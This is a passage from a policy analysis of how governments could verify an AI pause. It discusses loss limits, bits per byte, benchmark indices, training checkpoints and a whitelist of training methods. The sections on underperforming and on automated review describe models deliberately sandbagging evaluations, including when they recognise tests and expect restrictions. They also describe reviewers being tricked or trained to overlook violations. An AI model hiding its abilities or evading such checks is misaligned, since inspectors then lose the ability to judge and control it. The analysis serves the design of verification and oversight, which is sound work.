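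The unknown floor, E, also affects how precise the measurements must be. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence. At a log-perplexity of 0.76, an error of 0.01 changes the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 1.3 if E is 0 and 2.2 if E is 0.5.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate better methods from bigger budgets. An outsider can at least estimate the training compute for Microsoft's model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that pre-training used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 80 billion active parameters, that would mean about 110 trillion tokens of training data. This is a lot, so the true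 FLOP total may be lower. A verifier who collected a dozen pairs of loss and compute from one recipe could start to estimate the loss floor.

### Comparing different tokenizers

Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it depends on the developer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so the loss per token goes up even though the model is no worse.

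Suleyman could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test set. He put the model in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also pointed out that this was a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

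The total loss is the sum of the losses on all tokens. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from natural-log units to bits. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.70 and its tokens average 3.2 bytes. Model A's loss is 0.80 ÷ (0.693 × 4), or 0.29 bits per byte, and model B's is 0.32. Model B is therefore worse at predicting the text, even though its loss per token is lower.

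A law that set a minimum loss per token would also be easy to evade. If the minimum were 0.76, a developer could switch to longer tokens so that a model with the forbidden ability scored 0.85. Measuring loss in bits per byte prevents this and has no real drawback, so drafters have little reason to use another measure.

### Choosing and protecting the test text

Bits per byte doesn't correct for test text that favours one model. Pachocki chose OpenAI's code as the test text because the company relies on that measurement most. He concedes that it is not very informative about GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and that other developers use different test sets and training mixes. A model trained on a larger share of code will get a lower loss on code but won't necessarily be better at biology. Google DeepMind researchers also caution, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove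 a model is accurate.

OpenAI's code would be a poor choice for a treaty in any case, because OpenAI would have to show it to rivals or inspectors, and its own models may have seen a lot of similar code by the same programmers. The secret text described in the previous section would work better, with a separate limit for each subject of concern.

If test passages leak into the training data, the model predicts them too well and its measured loss comes out too low. That helps a company trying to impress investors but hurts one that must keep its loss above a limit during a pause. The second company is tempted to raise its measured loss, for instance by leaving out text that resembles the test and adding it in a later stage of training that nobody measures. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, because the developer doesn't know which text to leave out.

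The verifier should also measure loss throughout training and apply the limit to the lowest value. Post-training often makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the finished model could have a higher loss than the base model. Pachocki notes that newer methods can blur the line between training phases. If the verifier tested only the base model, a developer could therefore choose whichever checkpoint suited it and call that the base model.

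### The shape of OpenAI's graph

The loss on OpenAI's graph is nearly flat for almost three years and then falls steeply. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, or between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The loss falls quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and then to an unreleased model. He reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible.

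The tokenizer could account for some of the flat stretch. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then look no better than GPT-4, although its loss per byte was 5% lower. At an exponent of 0.05, that reduction is equivalent to at least 2.8 times the effective compute. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. A larger share of code in the training data might explain part of the fall.

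The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. How much this matters depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. If the standard deviation is 2, which is plausible for text in which most tokens are easy to predict and a few are very hard, 100,000 independent tokens would give a 95% interval of about ±0.012, and a million would give about ±0.004. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real intervals would be wider. But when two models are tested on the same text, the same passages tend to raise the loss of both, so the difference between their losses is more certain than either loss alone.

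Sampling error of that size can't produce a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but it could easily change the order of two similar models or determine whether a model at 0.705 had crossed a limit of 0.70. A verifier can fix this by using more text, which takes fairly little compute. Ord's concern would matter more if the choice of text caused the bend. OpenAI has all the models, so it could test this now by scoring the old and new base models on several unrelated collections and checking whether the same bend appears.

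### Post-training

The most serious weakness of a loss limit is that it covers only pre-training. Pachocki himself lists this among the challenges. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

If Mowshowitz is right about the graph, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5.2 would have met, or come very close to meeting, a loss limit that governments had set at GPT-4's level in 2023. Mowshowitz says perplexity misses "at least half the picture", and nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years seems not to have shown up in perplexity.

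OpenAI answers that post-training mostly brings out abilities that a model already gained in pre-training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that the training in the company's first reasoning experiments, in mid-2023, unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. On this view, GPT-4's loss was an early sign of what reasoning models would later do, and a limit on loss restricts the potential that post-training draws on.

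Even if that is true, it is only partly reassuring. A base model that stays within the limit today may become dangerous two years later, when somebody finds a better way to train it. If its weights are public, nobody can recall it. The drafter would have to set the limit with a margin for methods that don't exist yet.

Another reply is that no single measure has to be sufficient. Pachocki's proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements". Mowshowitz would begin by comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones, which avoids most of the problems with tokenizers and data. Those comparisons would show whether a company's pre-training was speeding up. In a pause, they would be enough to stop a company from exceeding its own reference model, but not to hold two companies to the same level.

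It is unclear whether other companies will report anything. Microsoft has committed to sharing its progress on a common test set. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who says he has no inside information, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contains equivalent numbers.

Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait before publishing such a figure. It recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Mowshowitz explains that if it published the figure now, investors might ask why it was not in the offering documents. A pause law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to give their held-out losses to the verifier in confidence.

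### Turning a benchmark score into compute

Held-out loss doesn't capture what post-training adds, so a verifier also has to test what the finished model can do. One way is to combine many benchmarks into an index and estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same score.

The verifier first measures k, the return to compute on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, using several models trained with the reference recipe at different sizes. Then

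equivalent compute = reference FLOP × exp((new score − reference score) ÷ k)

With the average k that Ho and colleagues found, the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about 500 times more compute. With their other values, the figure ranges from about 120 times (k = 0.22) to about 6,300 times (k = 0.12).

Even the lowest of these is far more than the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested for later post-training improvements. Some of the gain came from changes in pre-training and some from letting GPT-5 write for longer, so post-training doesn't account for all of it. But a developer who stayed within a loss limit and had a few years to work on post-training could plausibly gain more than tenfold.

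The spread also makes equivalent compute too uncertain to serve as the legal limit. A government could instead forbid any model that scores above a stated reference model on a fixed set of tests. Equivalent compute would then be useful mainly for deciding how far to lower the FLOP cap.

### Saturated and changing tests

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. In the kind of curve Ho and colleagues use, equal steps in capability might take a model from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. The last step adds only three points, and a handful of questions with wrong answer keys could hide it. A verifier who relied on an old test might see no difference between the reference model and a much stronger one.

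Index publishers deal with this by replacing tests. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the ten component tests in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, and the top model, GPT-5.2, scored 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests.

That would defeat the purpose of a legal limit. Suppose a law from September 2025 had banned any model that scored above 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached that month. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI* lists a score of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model. The law would allow it, though it is plainly stronger than the DeepSeek model.

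The law should therefore name the version and the exact questions. When those questions become too easy, the verifier can add harder ones, scoring the reference model on them first. This requires a working copy of the reference model and the software and settings for running it, so the parties should preserve these from the start.

Because an index averages scores from several tests, it can also hide the ability that worries a government. The nine tests cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. A pause meant to prevent models from helping with biological weapons needs tests on that subject, with their own limit.

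### Tuning to the test and underperforming on it

Under a limit, developers would stop tuning their models to popular tests, because a high score could lose them permission to continue. The reference model remains a problem because it may come from the competitive period before the pause, when developers had reason to tune to those tests.

If tuning raised the reference model's score by as much as the gap Ho and colleagues found between advertised and other benchmarks, a new model without such tuning could have about twice the reference's effective compute and still only match its score. Testing both models on questions written after they finished training would make the comparison fairer, because neither could have been tuned for those questions.

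Deliberate underperformance is the opposite problem and probably the harder one. A developer could train a model to fail certain questions unless the user supplies a password. A model might also underperform without the developer intending it, if it recognises a test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation, which would make this more likely at the levels a limit would cover.

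A verifier can test for a concealed ability by briefly training a copy of the model on similar questions with correct answers. A model that lacks the ability should improve slowly, while one that already has it may improve at once. The test is not conclusive, since a model can also learn some new abilities with little training. This hardly matters for a cap, because a model that gains a forbidden ability after a few hours of training is too close to the limit in either case.

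Held-out loss can also help inspectors detect abilities hidden on benchmarks. If a model predicts technical text about as well as GPT-6.2 but answers technical questions only as well as GPT-4, the inspectors have good reason to investigate. It would be difficult to hide an ability on benchmarks and also keep the loss high without damaging the model, because the loss is averaged over millions of ordinary tokens.

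### Extra compute when answering

As the Qwen3 scores showed, a model's results also depend on how long it is allowed to work. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 on the current index at its highest effort setting and 60 at "high". The gap is much larger on other tests. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, reports that o4-mini scored 21% at low effort and 41% at medium on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

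At high effort, o4-mini and o3 often failed to return an answer, so the organisers left those runs off the leaderboard. Verifiers need a rule for missing answers. Counting them as wrong would lower the model's score and so reward a developer whose model stalled during the test, so inspectors should fix the technical fault and repeat the run.

The limit should also specify how much compute the model may use on each question. One option is to test at several compute budgets, up to the largest that the people of concern could obtain, and to use the highest score. For a state weapons programme, that budget could be enormous, which would make the tests expensive. Inspectors could instead test at three or four smaller budgets and check whether the score was still rising as compute increased.

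Held-out loss does not depend on the effort level, because the model makes one prediction for each token. This makes loss easier to reproduce, but two models can have the same loss even if one becomes dangerous only when it works for a week on one problem and the other gains nothing from extra time.

### Stopping a run at a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A verifier can use these checkpoints to stop a run before it reaches the limit.

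Loss is well suited to tracking a run during pre-training because it is available from the start and takes very little compute to measure. Scoring a million tokens with a model that has 80 billion active parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a few billionths of what the Microsoft run may have used, so inspectors could measure loss every hour. Benchmarks are less suitable at this stage because an unfinished base model follows instructions badly and may fail questions it could answer after a little post-training.

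A stopping rule can't simply wait for the measured loss to reach the limit. Developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments to the model near the end of a run, and this lowers the loss quite suddenly. A checkpoint taken earlier makes the model look worse than it would be if the developer finished it properly. The rule therefore needs an allowance:

stopping level = limit + measurement error + possible fall before the next check + possible fall from finishing the run

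Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 0.76, the measurement could be off by 0.01, the loss could fall by 0.005 between checks, and finishing the run could lower it by another 0.02. Inspectors should then stop the main run when the loss reaches 0.795. The verifier can measure how much finishing the run lowers the loss by finishing a copy of an early checkpoint.

Someone could secretly finish training a checkpoint from a stopped run. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors stop the run at 9 × 10²³. Anyone who smuggled out the checkpoint, with the data and settings needed to continue, would have only 10²³ FLOP left to do. At MIRI's assumed speed, sixteen hidden H100s with enough memory for the model could do that in about ten weeks, compared with two years for the whole run. The weights should therefore stay inside the monitored data centre until the verifier clears them.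 If the developer won't agree to that, inspectors have to stop the run earlier, at a much higher loss.

Post-training needs its own checkpoints, with benchmarks in place of loss. Reinforcement learning raised the largest Qwen3 model's mathematics score by 15 points, an average of slightly less than two points every twenty steps. If the model improved fairly evenly, checks every twenty steps would have caught most of that rise in time to act. The verifier would have to set the stopping score below the reference model's score to leave room for jumps between checks and for later gains from better tools and longer reasoning.

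A finished model can also receive more post-training at any time. A developer that keeps the weights private can bring each new version to the verifier. Once the weights are public, anyone can continue the training, and inspectors can't enforce checkpoint rules on machines they can't see. If a developer intends to publish the weights, the model should therefore have to pass by a larger margin than one that stays on monitored servers.

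## Restricting new algorithms so that the cap can stay put

A fixed cap weakens because training methods improve. Governments could try to stop the methods from improving instead of repeatedly lowering the cap, so that a given amount of FLOP kept producing roughly the same capability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a MIRI paper, describes restricting algorithmic progress as a step that may become necessary, depending on how capable AI systems are. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

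Stopping methods and data from improving would also make it easier to choose a cap. MIRI thinks scaling laws might support some solid predictions if a halt actually did this.

### How MIRI's draft holds methods fixed

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts both the use of new methods and the search for them. Training runs in the monitored band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the treaty's technical authority maintains. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If inspectors found a newer method in a developer's code, they would treat it as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

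The draft defines methods broadly, to include network designs, optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters), tokenizers, ways of choosing and generating data, ways of splitting training across chips, and training algorithms, including those for post-training. The definition excludes anything that leaves the trained parameters unchanged, such as a better way of prompting. People can therefore still learn to get better results from an old model, and the authority would have to keep testing for such improvements.

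The research rules cover a wider field than the list:

| Type of research | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training methods that make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically cut the compute they need | Restricted |
| Training spread across many sites, or designed to get around the FLOP limits | Restricted |
| Better AI chips and better ways of making them | Restricted |
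| Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis | Allowed and encouraged |

The authority would sort restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work, or let anyone else do it within their borders.

The two restrictions support each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers a secret project with a small hidden cluster. The project might find a better method there, but it would want a large data centre to get the full benefit, and inspectors reviewing training code in such centres could catch the method. The list can't stop the project from using the method on its own hidden chips, so the draft also forbids the research. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning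 might need so little compute that nobody would ever submit a run for approval.

### Writing the list

Inspectors can date a published method from the paper that introduced it. Secret methods are harder to date, because a company could invent one during the pause and claim to have had it all along. The parties could require each company to deposit a sealed copy of its training code, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, on the cut-off date. If the company later relied on a secret method, it would have to show inspectors code that matched the deposit. The method could then be listed as approved for that company without being described to anyone else.

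The parties also have to decide how well established a method must be to go on the list. Researchers have published thousands of ideas that nobody has combined or tried in a large model. If the list included them, developers could spend years testing and combining them, and efficiency would keep rising without any new discoveries. Companies could also fill their deposits with untested ideas. A better rule would admit only methods that a developer had used in a finished model trained with at least 10²² FLOP before the cut-off date.

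Even that rule allows new combinations of methods. One developer may have the best network design and another the best way of filtering data, and a third could combine them. The strictest option is to approve whole recipes instead of separate methods. This would keep efficiency closest to its starting level, but companies with weak recipes would object because they would have no legal way to improve them.

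### New methods and new settings

Inspectors should be able to spot an entirely new component fairly easily. If a network contains a type of layer that no approved recipe has, they can refuse the run. Settings are harder to check, because every run needs dozens of numerical choices, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the model, and developers have to adjust them as they go. The draft's pre-approved small changes would cover routine adjustments.

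But a change of settings can improve efficiency as much as a new design. The Chinchilla rule only changed the balance between parameters and training data, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a nearly tenfold gain. If a list named only components, a developer who discovered another such rule could legally use it.

The list should therefore give a permitted range for each important setting and how that range varies with the size of the run. Inspectors could then treat a change as new if it altered the calculation or took a setting outside its range. Small changes within the ranges would still add up, since about fourteen improvements of 5% each would double efficiency.

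### Checking the data

A list of methods does little to hold data quality fixed, because a developer can leave its filtering program unchanged and pay experts to write better text. In the small-scale experiments described earlier, better data alone raised compute efficiency about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, if nothing else changed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after six years would match one of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

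Scher admits that data improvements may be hard to define in an agreement. His suggestions include limits on the share of training text that AI models write, which models may write it, and which subjects the data covers. Inspectors could use detection programs to look for AI-written text, but they would first have to confirm that the developer had trained on the data it showed them. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm this, but Scher thinks these methods need more work before anyone can rely on them.

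The parties could freeze the datasets, but models would then know nothing about events after the cut-off. A more practical rule would let developers add new text unless it raised efficiency by more than a small amount. The verifier would still have to measure that gain, by training two small models with the same approved recipe, one on the old data and one on the new.

### Exemptions for safety and narrow uses

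The draft exempts uses such as medical technology, as well as safety evaluations and anything else the head of the technical authority considers safe. The authority can presume that exempt runs in the monitored band deserve approval. Somebody then has to check that an exempt model stays narrow, and the best evidence is its training data. A model trained only on medical scans is unlikely to become a general assistant, but a model trained on most of the web and then on medical textbooks is already one.

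A method can also spread from a narrow use to a general one. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation, which a regulator might well have classed as a specific application. Governments can't realistically forbid every project that might produce the next Transformer, but they can keep such a method off the list of those permitted for general-purpose models, even if it stays legal in its original field.

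The authority will sometimes want to add methods to the list, for example one that makes models easier to monitor. It should test each addition with small runs and keep a running total of the efficiency gains, because ten additions that each improved efficiency by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6.

### A list or a multiplier

Checking a recipe against a list seems easier than calculating an efficiency multiplier, because the answer is just yes or no. The verifier doesn't need secret test text or a forecast across several orders of magnitude of compute. It can also reject a new post-training method without knowing how much the method helps, whereas the small pre-training tests described earlier would miss the method's effect entirely.

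The verifier still has to understand every part of the code and data, however, so the list does nothing to ease the dispute over trade secrets. Mistakes in applying the list are also worse than errors in measuring a multiplier. The verifier can allow for a multiplier's error range, but an inspector who wrongly classes a change as a mere setting could let through an efficiency gain of any size.

A sensible verifier would both keep a list of approved recipes and measure the efficiency of new ones. If the list is working, a new recipe should be about as efficient as the best approved ones. If no approved recipe has a multiplier above 1.5 and a new one scores 3, inspectors have probably missed something and should hold up the run until they find it. The measurement can be fairly crude because it only has to show when to investigate. Scher suggests a similar check on finished models, with investigations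 of unexplained capability gains, but warns that such a gain can't prove a violation by itself.

### Detecting forbidden research

Scher catalogues 28 measures for enforcing research restrictions but takes no position on which research to forbid. Eight of them target secret projects, twelve apply to declared organisations such as today's AI companies, five apply to declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could help. A US programme that offers people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money collected has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

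Scher favours automated review inside declared organisations. An AI system would read code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell human inspectors only whether they seemed to contain forbidden work. The inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered everything, and that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to overlook violations. Full-time inspectors could also work on site, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

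The argument that restricted research can be detected relies partly on its experiments needing a lot of compute. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The argument works better for later tests, because a project pushing the frontier eventually needs larger, more visible experiments, though one seeking modest gains might never need a test large enough to notice. Scher acknowledges that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

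Experts may be easier to watch than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. The head of an Amazon research laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Inspectors could interview people in such a group regularly and notice if several left their jobs at once. But far more people know enough to make smaller improvements. Scher estimates tens of thousands overall, and Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences.

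Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions, and says that some of the measures, especially those for checking how chips are used, still need significant development. His only figure for the overall effect is an informal guess that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the guess speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

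### Harmless research and vague rules

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to confine the damage to AI, where they admit the rules may have to be somewhat broad. The draft restricts methods that "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce compute, so a student who cuts training compute by 5% can't easily tell whether the restriction applies.

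Researchers could ask the authority for a ruling or register their plans in advance, and Scher thinks automated screening could make this quick, but he admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult. A developer who misjudges what the list allows loses a training run, while a researcher who misjudges the research ban might go to prison. That is a good reason to enforce the list strictly and reserve criminal penalties for clear cases.

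US atomic energy laws make information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen. No court has settled whether this is constitutional. In the best-known case, the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the suit before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably raise the same constitutional question, while rules about what a data centre may run seem less likely to.

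Safety research presents a harder conflict. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about a similar plan, asks whether a publication ban would cover safety work that might also make models more capable. Its author fears that an underground laboratory would then win the race without access to what safety researchers had learned. The worry is reasonable, because researchers developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it also made models far more useful. The draft could allow most safety work as controlled research, with the authority sharing results privately among approved groups. The ban would still make safety research slower and less open, which is a real drawback because the pause is supposed to give that research time.

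### Secret state programmes

Governments could also run forbidden research themselves. Barnett points out that states which refuse inspectors access to military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research. Such a refusal is a problem even if no secret programme exists, because rivals need a way to confirm that there isn't one. Researchers might also move to countries that don't cooperate.

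The draft provides for inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and up to twenty inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model on paper because the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no state has ever requested an inspection of a suspected site under it. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted.

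Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the remaining work. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Governments can also give researchers less reason to join one by paying them to work on permitted projects, which would be cheap compared with searching for hidden laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

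### When AI systems do the research

Watching a small group of experts helps much less if AI systems can replace them. Scher notes that a secret project now needs both skilled people and compute, but would need only compute once AI systems could do the research. Anyone can copy such a system, and it has no job to leave, so there is no departure to investigate. METR found that AI use probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that watching experts is already becoming less effective.

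Governments could respond by monitoring what models do in declared data centres. AI companies already screen requests for help with weapons, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. States could also allow chips to run only approved models. People would object less to this surveillance than to surveillance of researchers. But both measures depend on knowing where the chips are, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

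A treaty could also try to keep new models from learning to do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research ability. The first rule would probably prevent developers from training good programming assistants during the pause, and neither rule would affect capable models whose weights people already have.

A US bill from September 2026 is more direct. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that it would forbid "AI building AI", in the words of its co-sponsor Greg Casar, and that executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. The threat of prison might deter a company, but it would have little effect on a foreign government or an anonymous group with a downloaded model.

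### The erosion that remains

Scher's guess about remaining research effort gives a rough idea of how fast methods might still improve outside the monitored data centres. Suppose efficiency was rising tenfold a year when the ban began, and a share s of the earlier effort continues. The research model that Whitfill and colleagues used then gives an efficiency multiplier A after t years of

A^β = 1 + β × ln 10 × s^λ × t

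The model was designed for compute spent on experiments, so it applies only loosely to all research effort. The table keeps λ ÷ β at 0.95, as before. Cutting effort to a tenth at first cuts progress to a tenth if λ is 1, and to about a third if λ is 0.5.

| Effort that continues | λ = 1, after 5 years | λ = 1, after 10 years | λ = 0.5, after 5 years | λ = 0.5, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
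| 10% | 2.1× | 3.2× | 7.6× | 20× |
| 1% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 2.5× | 4.5× |

If algorithmic efficiency instead improved tenfold every year, it would be 100,000 times higher after five years. Even a ban that didn't stop all the research would therefore help greatly, provided AI systems didn't make up for the missing researchers.

Nobody inspects runs below 10²² FLOP, and MIRI calls it a gamble to assume that illicit research won't make them dangerous. With the table's worst multiplier, 20 after ten years, a run of that size would have an effective compute of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, still only a fifth of the cap. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s is more worrying, and lowering the cap would not stop it. It can perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which the same multiplier would raise to an effective 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap.

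In monitored data centres, the cap would still have to fall to offset the remaining gains, which would come from better data, permitted changes of settings and inspectors' mistakes. If those gains were 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which data alone improved in the small experiments, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11 years to reach 10²², compared with two years if the gains were tenfold a year.

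No government could know in advance that its restrictions would slow progress that much, so it would be safer to start with the tenfold schedule and slow the cuts only after repeated small-scale tests showed that new recipes were hardly more efficient than the approved ones.
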